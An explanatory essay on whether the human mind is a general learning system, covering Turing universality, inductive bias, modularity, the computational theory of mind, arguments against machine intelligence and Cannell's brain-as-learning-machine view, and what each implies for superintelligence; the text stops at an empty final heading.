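# Is the human mind a general learning system, and what would that mean for superintelligence?

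## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how the human mind learns so many different things. Some think it is a general learning system, meaning one that uses the same machinery to learn skills and knowledge in many unrelated domains. Others think it is a collection of specialized mechanisms that evolved for particular tasks, or a fairly modest learner that becomes powerful because it inherits what earlier generations worked out. The disagreement bears on superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually all domains of interest, because people who forecast such systems often start from a view of what the human mind is.

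The question arises from the puzzle of how people learn to do things their ancestors never did. Human brains evolved among hunter-gatherers, who tracked animals, gathered plants and kept up with one another's alliances. Their descendants learn to solve equations, land an aircraft in a crosswind and play chess, often within a few years.

*Homo methodologicus and the origin of science and civilisation* credits the puzzle to the psychologist Steven Pinker and answers that people needed logical reasoning to make lunar calendars and abstraction to make stone tools, and later used the same abilities for calculus and surrealist art. *The evolution of language by sexual selection* argues that human intelligence seems to go far beyond what life on the savannah required, and that the savannah was not so much harder than the rainforest that it could easily explain the gap between people and chimpanzees.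 *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* argues that small changes to social tolerance, attention, working memory and self-control were enough to produce the gap, because people then built information-rich environments that helped each new generation to read, write and calculate.

These papers largely agree about what people can do but disagree about what makes it possible, so listing human accomplishments will not resolve the disagreement.

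### Three meanings of "general"

The plainest meaning of "general" is broadly skilled, as in a person who can cook, drive, keep accounts and comfort a friend. This breadth describes performance without explaining its cause. A hospital, for example, treats a great range of illnesses because it employs many specialists, none of whom treats everything.

A different claim is that one mechanism serves many domains. A domain-general mechanism is a mental process that works on any kind of content. Association is the usual example, since an animal can learn to link events involving food, predators or sounds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes another candidate, the human grasp of relations between relations (A is to A as B is to B), which some psychologists think influences abstract thought, causal reasoning and the understanding of other minds. Having a domain-general mechanism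 does not guarantee a broad range of abilities, since sea slugs also learn by association but have a small repertoire.

In the strongest sense, a general learning system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued in a 2025 dispute with the AI researcher Yann LeCun that humans are general in this sense.

People easily confuse these meanings. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, separate two claims that they often find conflated: that an educated adult can do a wide range of things, and that human intelligence can specialise in any given task, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They object that both claims define generality in human terms and then treat humans as the model of it. This objection is strong against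 breadth, because somebody has to choose which tasks count, but weaker against the claim about everything computable, because mathematicians can define that range without mentioning people.

Psychologists derive the statistical factor *g* from the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. It is a fourth matter because it describes differences between people, not the range of things a human mind can learn.

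### Turing machines and universality

"Computable" has an exact meaning that comes from a 1936 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing. He described an imaginary machine with a long tape of cells, a head that reads the symbol in one cell at a time, a finite number of internal states, and a table of rules. The table determines what the machine does next for each combination of state and symbol.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine that adds one to a number using only four rules. The number *n* appears on the tape as a row of *n* + 1 ones, so 2 is 111, and every other cell holds a 0.

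| State | Symbol under the head | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | move right | A |
| A | 0 | write 1 | B |
| B | 1 | move left | B |
| B | 0 | move right | C |

The machine starts in state A on the leftmost 1 of 111. It moves right past all three ones, finds a 0, writes a 1 there and enters state B. It then moves left past four ones to a 0, steps back to the right and enters state C. The table has no rule for state C, so the machine stops. After nine steps, the tape holds 1111, which stands for 3.

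Changing the table changes what the machine does. De Mol (2018), in *Turing Machines*, works through 3 + 4, using n + 1 ones to represent the number n. The tape starts with a block of four ones and a block of five, separated by a 0. The machine replaces the 0 with a 1 and erases two ones from the left, leaving eight ones, which represent 7.

So far, every task needs its own machine. Turing also described a universal machine, which can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given enough time and memory. The other machine's table is written in code on the tape, next to the input. The universal machine looks up the coded rule that applies, follows it, and looks up the next one. Given the four rules above and 111, it produces 1111, and given the rules for addition, it adds, all without any change to its own table. Computer scientists call a system Turing complete if it can carry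 out any computation that a universal machine can.

The Church–Turing thesis connects these devices with the ordinary idea of following a procedure. The logician Alonzo Church reached an equivalent result independently of Turing. The thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective method". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* defines this as a method that consists of finitely many exact instructions, finishes in finitely many steps, can be carried out by a person with only paper and pencil, and requires no insight or ingenuity from that person. Nobody can prove the thesis outright, because the idea of following a procedure is informal. But the evidence for it is good. Logicians have tried many quite different ways of making the idea exact, and all of them have picked out the same class of functions.

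In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did sums for a living, and Turing was describing that person's work. The claim that everything a brain does is computation goes beyond the thesis and needs its own argument. A "universal" machine also cannot answer every question. Turing proved that no machine of this kind can decide, for every statement in a standard system of logic, whether the statement follows from that system's rules.

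Real devices only approximate a universal machine, because their memory is finite. De Mol points out that some computable functions may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. A laptop has a finite number of possible states, but O'Reilly's *Computer Science* puts that number at more than two to the power of one billion for a computer with one gigabyte of memory. For most purposes, the difference between a laptop and a true universal machine doesn't matter.

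A person with a pencil and enough paper approximates a universal machine in the same way. Anyone who can follow the four rules above can also follow the rules of a chess program, and would then play its moves without knowing why they were good. A billion steps, which a modern processor completes in a second or less, would take the person about 32 years at one step per second without sleep.

Universality, in the sense of being able to execute any procedure, is easy to achieve. An office computer from 1990 had it, up to the limits of its memory, but learned nothing by itself. Learning consists of finding procedures from experience, so showing that a mind is universal in this sense does not show that it can learn.

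### Inductive bias and modules

Suppose a learner sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 and has to supply the next one. Doubling gives 16, while adding two, then four, then six gives 14. Both rules fit the data, so the learner needs some preference of its own to pick an answer. The assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data are called its inductive bias. Goldfeder and colleagues rest part of their case on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a 1997 mathematical result showing that no single learning algorithm or search strategy works best on every problem, so how well an algorithm does depends on how well it suits the problems it is used on.

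Even the most general learner in the theoretical literature has a bias. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe AIXI, an idealised agent that begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world and revises the odds as observations come in. It gives simpler environments more weight at the start. If *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates an environment, the starting weight is in proportion to 2^(−*K*), so an environment that needs ten more bits of program begins with about a thousandth of the weight. The same weights give a measure of intelligence, the Legg–Hutter score:

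score of an agent = sum over all computable environments of 2^(−*K*) × the reward the agent can expect there

AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. It is impossible to build because no computer can calculate what it would do, so programs can only approximate it. Practical systems need much stronger biases. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails on nearly every realistic problem, including chess, and that breakthroughs have come from better assumptions and from shortcuts that shrink the search.

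People must have some inductive bias. The open question is whether their biases are broad, like a preference for simple rules, or narrow, like an expectation that certain patterns of light are faces.

A module is a mental mechanism with narrow biases, specialised for one kind of problem or information. Most writers who use the word assume that evolution shaped these mechanisms. The philosopher Jerry Fodor brought the idea into cognitive science in 1983 with a demanding list of features. *The modular mind and psychiatry* (Ilie and Jaeggi, 2025) reviews these features, which include handling one type of information, working fast and automatically, having no access to what the rest of the mind knows, and breaking down in a characteristic way. Fodor thought that perception was modular but reasoning was not. Evolutionary psychologists have since dropped most of the list, kept functional specialisation,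 and applied the idea to the whole mind.

Ilie and Jaeggi make two points that bear on the puzzle about algebra and chess. First, they use the anthropologist Dan Sperber's distinction between a module's proper domain, the information it evolved to process, and its actual domain, the information that triggers it now. The system for recognising faces evolved for human faces but also responds to caricatures and to objects that happen to look like faces. A mind made of modules could therefore do things that no ancestor did. Second, modules can learn. The capacity to recognise faces may be universal, but people still have to learn what their neighbours look like. A modular ability can therefore also be a learned one, and the camps disagree about whether the same machinery does the learning in unrelated domains.

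### Superintelligence and its three forms

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He excluded companies and the scientific community. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a similar definition, which *AI as IA* (2025) quotes, covering any mind that far outdoes human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". That phrase excludes systems like Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because it was superhuman at chess but useless at everything else.

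Genewein and colleagues use a much stricter definition. Their artificial superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. A machine that beat every individual person at everything would meet Bostrom's definition but might not meet this one, so two people who disagree about whether superintelligence is feasible may be using different definitions.

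Bostrom's book divides superintelligence into three forms. One of these, speed superintelligence, does what a human mind does, only faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reprints Bostrom's example of a detailed computer emulation of a human brain. Running at ten thousand times normal speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Genewein and colleagues point out that faster thinking would not speed up experiments on organisms, economies or the weather, unless someone can simulate those systems precisely enough.

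In *Collective superintelligence*, Leo and Pablo define the term as a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Bostrom imagined an Earth with so many people that 700,000 scientific geniuses would be alive at once, assuming one per ten billion people. When readers discussed Bostrom's chapter in *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide, one objected that Europe had under 200 million people in 1700 and still had Newton, and that the bottleneck in science is organisation. Others replied that Newton's generation had easier discoveries left to make. Digital minds might avoid some of the organisational problems, since identical copies could directly share what each has learned.

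*Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, defines a quality superintelligence as a system that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom compared the gap between such a system and people to, roughly, the gap between people and chimpanzees. A chimpanzee would presumably not learn algebra even if it had a thousand years.

Bostrom argued that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so they differ more in what they can do directly than in what they can ultimately achieve. Of these forms, quality superintelligence depends most on what human minds are like, and it is in tension with universality. If a person with enough paper can execute any program, they can execute a superintelligent machine's program, so no computable task is strictly beyond human reach. *Superintelligence 5* allows for this by summarising Bostrom's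 definition as covering tasks that humans cannot do *in practice*. Views differ on whether a purely practical barrier amounts to a difference in kind or just a very large difference in speed and memory.

### Two separate questions

Whether people are general is a question about human psychology, and whether machines can greatly exceed people is a question about what engineers could build. An answer to one does not settle the other, and either answer to the first can be used to argue for or against the possibility of such machines.

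Either view of the human mind, as a general learner or as a collection of specialized abilities, can be used to argue for or against superintelligence. Someone who thinks people are general learners may argue that brain tissue already achieves general learning, so a machine with the same kind of learning and better hardware would go further. Or they may argue that a mind which can already learn anything learnable leaves no room for a higher kind of mind. Someone who thinks people are specialists may argue that human ability is easy to surpass, as chess programs showed long ago. Or they may argue that intelligence always comes as a set of special tools, which gives much less reason to expect a machine that is superior at everything. Speed and numbers complicate all four arguments, since a machine with no new kind of thought could still run ten thousand times faster than a person, or as a million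 copies.

The main views differ on how human minds work and what that implies for machines. The computational theory of mind holds that thinking is the processing of stored representations by rules, whatever material carries it out, so a machine would not need brain tissue to match human thought. Others see the brain as a general learning machine that uses much the same process for sight, language and reasoning, and many of them expect artificial learners to overtake it. The physicist David Deutsch regards people as universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood, and concludes that machines could outdo them only in speed and memory. Some evolutionary psychologists explain human versatility by a large set of evolved modules, each specialised for a particular task, and some of them therefore doubt that an all-purpose superior intellect is a coherent idea. Researchers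 who stress cumulative culture, the knowledge each generation inherits and adds to, attribute much of human ability to it and less to the individual brain. LeCun and like-minded critics argue that no finite mind, human or artificial, is general, but still expect machines to surpass people at a great many tasks. Another group traces the difference between humans and other animals to information capacity, the amount a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. This view leaves open whether more capacity would bring new kinds of thought or only more of the same.

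## The mind as computation, and whether a machine could match it

According to the computational theory of mind, thinking consists of applying rules to stored representations. A representation is anything in a mind that stands for something, such as the belief that the shop closes at six. Someone who holds that belief and sees that it is half past six will conclude that the shop is closed. On this theory, the person's brain has applied a rule to two representations and produced a third, much as a Turing machine follows its table of rules to turn 111 into 1111.

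The theory took shape over about thirty years. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described simplified neurons that fire only when enough of their inputs are active. A neuron that fires only when both its inputs are active computes "and", one that fires when either is active computes "or", and an input that blocks firing provides "not". Networks of these units can compute any logical function of their inputs, so brain cells looked like plausible parts for a computer. Turing argued in 1950 that a machine's conversation could be enough reason to say that it thinks.

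Around 1960 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that mental states are like the states listed in a computing machine's table of instructions. On this view, a state is a belief or a pain because of its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. Fodor added in 1975 that mental representations form a language of thought with its own grammar. That would explain why anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog.

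Putnam's point about material is the most important one for machines. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) points out that many different algorithms can sort a list, and that brains, computers, water pipes or a crowd of people could carry them out. If thinking is like sorting in this respect, it doesn't require neurons.

### From matching people to exceeding them

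Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman gave an early version of the argument from this theory to thinking machines in 1963, in a passage that van Rooij and colleagues quote. They described a working hypothesis among AI researchers that human thinking is wholly information processing, that science can explain it completely, and that people can program digital computers to carry out whatever science explains. With the missing steps filled in, and an extension to superintelligence, the argument runs like this:

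1. Human thinking is information processing in the nervous system.
2. All of that processing is computation of a kind that a Turing machine can carry out.
3. A universal machine can carry out any such computation, given enough time and memory.
4. So some program would give a computer every intellectual ability that people have.
5. People can find that program, or a different one that does as well, and can build a computer that runs it at a useful speed.
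6. So people can build machines that match people.
7. The human brain is not the limit of what such machines can do, because more speed, more memory, more copies or a better program would bring greater ability.
8. So people can build machines that exceed people.

The computational theory supplies only the first two premises. Premise 3 is mathematics, and premise 5 is a prediction about engineering. The step from "match" to "exceed" depends entirely on premise 7, which someone could reject while accepting the whole computational theory.

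Premise 7 also combines several claims, some much better supported than others. It is hard to see why a program that matches a person would stop working on a faster computer, or why there could be only one copy of it. Human brains are limited in size by the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and data centres have neither limit. It is much less clear whether a better program would bring new kinds of thought or only do the existing kinds faster.

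The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport defends the steps up to 4. In *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), he argues that computability is a mathematical notion, so only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable, and no such argument has won general acceptance. Mathematicians do accept proofs that other problems are not computable, such as Turing's halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Rapaport's point about the burden of proof is fair, but the absence of a disproof is weak evidence that a program for cognition exists, and it doesn't show how hard that program would be to find.

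Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith attack premise 5 in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that the brain is a complex system, that mathematics cannot predict the behaviour of complex systems, and that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software. They conclude that machines cannot reach human-level intelligence and therefore cannot exceed it.

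Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies by distinguishing emulation from simulation. A machine emulating a person doing sums would have to go through the same steps in the same way, while a machine simulating the person only has to get the same answers. Most AI researchers want simulation, and it doesn't have to be perfect, since human ability varies and a machine only has to fall within the human range. This reply seems decisive to me. Rapaport also notes that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that known mathematical techniques fail, which leaves open whether techniques not yet invented could succeed.

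 Chess programs overtook the best human players without emulating anybody's brain.

### A memory that can be written and read

The computational theory requires stored representations, and researchers have long disputed how brains store them. The psychologist Randy Gallistel and Adam Philip King argued in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009) that a mind, like a computer, needs a memory it can write to and later read from. They reasoned that computation combines values that often arrive at different times, so the brain has to store the earlier value in a form it can still use when the later one arrives.

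One of their main examples is the desert ant. It wanders in search of food, sometimes for more than a hundred metres, and then runs almost straight back to its nest. Suppose it walks 3 metres east, 4 metres north and 1 metre west. It is now 2 metres east and 4 metres north of its nest. To work this out, it must keep a running total, which means repeatedly reading the old total, adding the latest movement and writing the result to memory.

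Scrub jays seem to need richer records. In experiments that Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson published in 1998, jays hid worms and peanuts. After four hours, the birds searched mainly where they had hidden worms, which they prefer. After 124 hours, birds that had learned that worms rot searched for peanuts instead. A jay must therefore remember what it hid, where, and roughly how long ago.

A device without writable memory could in principle do what the ant does, but it would need a separate internal state for every possible total. To distinguish 1,000 distances and 360 directions, it would need 360,000 states and rules for moving between them. Gallistel and King thought this approach hopeless for animals that track many quantities at once.

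Most neuroscientists think long-term memory is stored in synapses, the connections between neurons, which grow stronger or weaker with experience. Gallistel and King objected that a connection's strength is a poor record of facts. The strength might depend on how often two events occurred together, how far apart they were and how long ago they occurred. Nobody can recover all of those from a single number, just as nobody can tell whether a total of 12 came from 5 and 7 or 3 and 9. They suggested looking for memory in molecules inside the cell, since cells already store and read information in DNA.

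Some evidence fits their suggestion. In 2014 Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues trained individual cells in the cerebellum of ferrets to pause their firing after a delay of a fraction of a second. The researchers stimulated the input fibres directly, so the input carried no obvious timing signal, and the cells seemed to have stored the delay internally. But the experiment tested only one type of cell and one kind of learning, which is much simpler than remembering where food is.

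Defenders of the standard view can point out that networks of ordinary connections also hold values. Fruit flies have a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity shifts as the fly turns, so its position tracks the fly's heading, even in the dark. Artificial neural networks store huge numbers of retrievable facts in their connection strengths, so it is hard to argue that connections can't hold facts. But language models also keep the text of the current conversation in a separate store and consult it at each step. Gallistel and King's claim about the kind of memory computation needs therefore looks stronger than their claim about where brains keep that memory.

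The dispute matters more for human generality than for machines, because every computer has a memory it can write to and read from. A universal machine needs such a memory, and if the brain's version is small or unreliable, people come close to universality only with pencil and paper.

### Modules, general learning and Fodor's doubt

People who accept the computational theory of mind can still disagree about how general the human mind is. Steven Pinker's *How the Mind Works* (1997) combines the theory with the view that the mind consists of many specialized systems that evolved. Researchers who think the brain uses one learning process for nearly everything usually accept the theory too. Computers can work either way. A company could run separate programs for payroll, stock control and weather forecasts, or train one learning program to do all three.

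Watching what people do is not enough to settle whether the mind is a general learning system. Van Rooij and colleagues note that many algorithms can produce the same behaviour and many physical systems can run each algorithm, so the number of candidate explanations is the number of algorithms multiplied by the number of ways to implement them. Evidence about generality has to come from things like the errors people make, how children develop, and which abilities brain damage removes together.

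Fodor did as much as anyone to establish the computational theory, but he also became one of its sharpest critics. He thought it worked well for perception, which he considered modular, but not for what he called central cognition, the reasoning people use to decide what to believe and do. He explains the problem in his 2000 book *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, titled in reply to Pinker's *How the Mind Works*.

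Central cognition can draw on anything a person knows. For example, a forecast of no wind seriously complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but is irrelevant to a plan to drive there. Whether the forecast matters depends on the person's other plans and beliefs, not on the forecast alone. But the rules of a classical computer program respond to the form of the particular symbols they are applied to, so the program must check either all its stored information or only a preselected part.

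Checking every belief quickly becomes impractical because beliefs can matter in combination, and a person with a million beliefs has about 500 billion pairs alone. A system that checks only a preselected part of its beliefs is a module in Fodor's sense, and it will miss anything relevant outside that part. Fodor concluded that central cognition is not modular and is not explained by computation as psychologists then understood it.

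AI researchers knew a version of this difficulty as the frame problem, originally the problem of working out which facts stay the same after an action. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, classes Fodor's argument as an argument about intractability. A problem is intractable if the work needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no computer could finish the large cases. The frame problem is intractable in general, but Guerzhoy notes that Fodor does not claim people always solve it exactly.

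One reply is that people often forget to check the forecast, so a mind could manage with fallible shortcuts instead of searching everything it knows. One such shortcut would be a memory in which thinking about sailing tends to bring wind to mind. Fodor answered that choosing the right shortcut also depends on context, so the same problem arises again. He had little patience with assurances that some computation could do the job, remarking that "possible in principle bakes no bread" in a reply to Pinker that van Rooij and colleagues quote.

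Since then, machines have done a good deal of open-ended reasoning. Mathematical research is a fair test, because a proof may depend on an idea from an apparently unrelated field. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls writing in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of the informal proofs in a research paper. Less than five years later, AI models were finding the proofs themselves. It is no longer plausible that computation cannot select what is relevant from a very large body of knowledge, though Fodor may still have been right that the programs he knew could not explain central cognition, and people may reason quite differently from language models.

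### Gödel's theorem and the Chinese room

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose deny premise 2, that all human thinking is Turing-machine computation. They start from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem covers any system of axioms and rules that a machine could apply, that is strong enough for basic arithmetic and that never proves a contradiction. Gödel showed how to construct, for each such system, a statement usually called G, which amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it would prove something false, so it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

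Lucas argued in 1961 that a human mathematician can see that G is true while the machine cannot prove it. He concluded that no machine is equal to the human mind, because the same argument works against any machine. Penrose developed the argument from the late 1980s and proposed that the brain uses physical processes that no Turing machine can reproduce.

The problem is the condition that the system never proves a contradiction. The mathematician can prove only that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, and the system can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. That is reasonable to believe of ordinary arithmetic, but a program that matched all of human reasoning would be so complicated that nobody could see that it was consistent by inspecting it. Even experts' intuitions about consistency can be wrong. Gottlob Frege,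 one of the founders of modern logic, thought his axioms were sound until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

Turing had already given another reply, which was that Gödel's theorem limits machines that never make mistakes. People make many mistakes, so a machine could match them and make mistakes too. The mathematical results that Fortnow describes don't refute Lucas and Penrose, who claim that every machine must miss some truths, but they make the argument much less interesting in practice. Computers now find proofs that mathematicians had failed to find, which would be surprising if mathematical insight needed something beyond computation.

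Even if Penrose were right, it would not directly follow that no machine could match the mind. Guerzhoy notes that Penrose allows that human thought may be computation in some wider sense, though not the kind a Turing machine can do. If brains use unusual physics, engineers might one day build devices that use it too.

John Searle raised a different kind of objection in 1980 with his Chinese room argument. He imagined sitting in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, though he understands no Chinese. A computer following the same rules has nothing that Searle lacks, so he concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

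One common reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole system of person, rules and records understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head without understanding any Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about who is right.

For superintelligence, the important part of Searle's story is his stipulation that the room performs as well as a Chinese speaker. His argument denies only that it understands. A room that produced cures for diseases or plans for a coup would be just as useful or dangerous whether or not anything inside understood them. Rapaport makes a related point about the word "simulation", which is that a computer that writes music in the style of Bach really does write music, whether or not the music is good. The Chinese room matters a great deal to the question of whether a machine has a mind, but it gives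 no reason to expect that machines will fall short of people at any task.

### Is human-like thinking too hard to learn?

Van Rooij and colleagues accept the computational theory but conclude that nobody will build a human-like machine in the foreseeable future. They dispute premise 5, that people can find the right program, and offer a mathematical proof that finding it by learning from data is intractable.

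The proof concerns an imaginary engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real one. Ingenia can draw any number of examples of situations paired with what people do in them, free of errors and bias, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Ingenia must find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves in a roughly human way.

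The standard for success is very low. For each situation *s*, there is a set *B* of possible behaviours and a smaller set *B_s* of behaviours that people might actually show. A program that picked at random would land in the smaller set with probability |*B_s*| / |*B*|. Ingenia's program, *A*, has to satisfy

probability that *A*(*s*) is in *B_s* ≥ |*B_s*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

where *n* is the length of the description of a situation and ε(*n*) is a small margin. The margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show 10 of them, guessing succeeds 1 percent of the time, and Ingenia only has to do slightly better. Even that need not happen on every attempt, so long as the probability of success isn't negligible.

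Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for this task would also solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. That problem starts with a source of binary strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and a guarantee that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does appreciably better than chance. The problem is to determine which is true. A 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that it is intractable.

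If Ingenia had a fast learning method, someone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. They would feed the method the labelled strings as if the strings were situations and the labels were human behaviours, test the resulting program on new strings, repeat the process several times and keep the best program. If that program beat chance, a perfect predictor must exist, and if it didn't, there almost certainly isn't one. Solving Perfect-vs-Chance quickly is supposed to be impossible, so Ingenia cannot have a fast method.

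Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys", which are impressive in casual tests but very unlike people in rigorous ones. They also apply this conclusion to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception. They argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would also be a fast way to build the whole.

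In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds the flaw in the step where labelled strings stand in for human behaviour. The strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is one particular source, and it is highly structured. Chess players mostly make legal moves, and writers mostly follow grammar. A learning method might work well on human behaviour but fail on arbitrary strings. Such a method would not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction.

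Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out a task machines learned years ago. If it is applied to labelling the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, instead of to human behaviour, the same reasoning implies that no machine can feasibly learn to label them. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones, which is trivial. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had an inductive bias that suited natural images, and a suitable bias might likewise make human behaviour learnable.

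A defender of the proof might argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so records of human behaviour include the outputs of arbitrary algorithms, some of which are unlearnable. Guerzhoy answers that it isn't clear that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is so limited. They use pen and paper, and if the data include the written steps, learning may become much easier. If the data omit those steps, the task may be hard only because useful information has been withheld, as when a learner has to predict a secret code without seeing the key.

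This reply defeats the proof as it stands, but it doesn't show that human-like thinking is learnable, and Guerzhoy says so. A successful proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

The theorem also concerns whether machines can learn to behave like people, whereas superintelligence depends on how capable they are. A machine could choose moves, designs or proofs that no person would choose and still outperform people at games, design and mathematics. Van Rooij and colleagues treat human-like and human-level systems together, but a valid proof that machines cannot learn to behave like people would not rule out machines becoming as capable as people in some other way.

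Arguments of this sort also depend on unproven assumptions, chiefly that P does not equal NP, which roughly means that computers cannot quickly solve some problems whose solutions they can quickly check. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI refuted a stronger assumption in October 2026, the Exponential Time Hypothesis about the logic puzzle 3-SAT. Arguments that relied on it to show that a problem is hard have lost that support, though their conclusions may still be true, and P versus NP remains open. The new method has no practical use so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to trying every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

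Guerzhoy also argues from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here, and Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the standard view that P does not equal NP than to believe in such an accident. A simpler possibility is that producing human-level minds was never intractable. However, the theorem is about learning from samples of human behaviour, which evolution did not do, so evolution's success does not directly contradict it. Evolution also took billions of years, whereas van Rooij and colleagues make their firmest predictions about the next few decades.

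## The view that the brain is a general learning machine

The computational theory of mind leaves open where the brain's programs come from. One answer is that the brain learns nearly all of them, using much the same procedure for sight, speech and arithmetic. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle gave this idea its classic form in 1978. He noticed that the neocortex, the folded sheet that makes up most of the human brain, looks much the same almost everywhere. It has about six layers of similar cells with similar connections, even though different patches handle vision, touch and language. Mountcastle proposed that every patch performs the same basic operation on whatever signals reach it. On this view, the visual cortex handles vision only because it receives signals from the eyes.

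The cortex's uniform appearance doesn't show that it learns. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, connects the two in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), the second part of his *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. He argues that if every patch of cortex runs roughly the same procedure, something else must explain why adult patches do such different things, and different experience would explain it. Engineers have trained networks of a single design, the transformer, to produce text, images, music or robot movements.

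Byrnes accepts that the cortex isn't completely uniform. A map from 2016 distinguishes 180 areas, and some parts have three layers while others have more than six. He regards these differences as different settings of one procedure, partly because three-layer cortex changes gradually into six-layer cortex. A learning network can gain or lose layers and keep working, whereas a program for sorting lists couldn't gradually become one for solving logic puzzles and stay useful at every stage. The gradual change is reasonable evidence for a shared procedure but weaker evidence that the cortex starts without knowledge, because evolution could have set the connection strengths in advance, differently in each patch, and the patches would look just as similar.

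### Cannell's universal learning machine

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, extended the idea to the whole brain in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). Unlike an ordinary universal machine, which runs whatever program someone gives it, his universal learning machine develops its own program. It has an initial bias towards some programs over others, a reward function that scores results, and a learning algorithm that keeps revising the program to increase the reward.

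On Cannell's account, a newborn's brain contains the learning and reward machinery, a rough layout of connected regions, and a small library of simple circuits for basic sensing and movement, which he compares to a computer's operating system. People learn the rest, including how to recognise faces, speak, reason and plan. He estimates that 99.999 percent of the information in an adult mind comes from culture.

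He doesn't show how he got that number, but comparing storage gives about the same result. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, or about 8 billion bits. In a later essay, Cannell estimates that the brain has 200 trillion synapses storing about 5 bits each, or a million billion bits in total. The genome therefore has less than a thousandth of one percent of the information needed to specify every connection. It could still hold compact instructions for a great many evolved specialists. The number of bits also doesn't measure importance, since a few bits that make sugar rewarding can influence what an animal learns for the rest of its life.

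Cannell also explains how learned parts could combine to do something new. He thinks the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, work as a switchboard for the cortex. In his simplified model, 100 patches of cortex have 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible routes between them, and the basal ganglia learn when to open or close each route. To compare two sounds, for instance, the brain might send the first to a patch that can hold it briefly, then send both to a patch that detects differences. Learning a sequence of such switches amounts to learning a program. Cannell is unsure whether the real basal ganglia control each route separately.

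Cannell's direct evidence comes mostly from experiments in which cortex took on a sense it does not normally process. A reader of the essay objected that brain regions have nearly the same jobs in everyone, and that damage to one region can remove a single ability, such as recognising faces. Cannell replied that a region's job could follow from its position, since the region nearest the input from the eyes will learn to process vision, and that damaging a region also destroys whatever it has learned. If he is right, those facts fit both views equally well.

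He defends human generality in a similar way. An Intel 486, a computer chip from 1989, could not finish some computations in a human lifetime, yet it was a universal computer up to the limits of its memory. So a person's failure to learn something may only show a lack of time or capacity. Cannell attributes many reasoning errors to things people haven't learned yet. This is consistent, but it makes his hypothesis very hard to refute by observing what people fail to learn.

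### Byrnes's two subsystems

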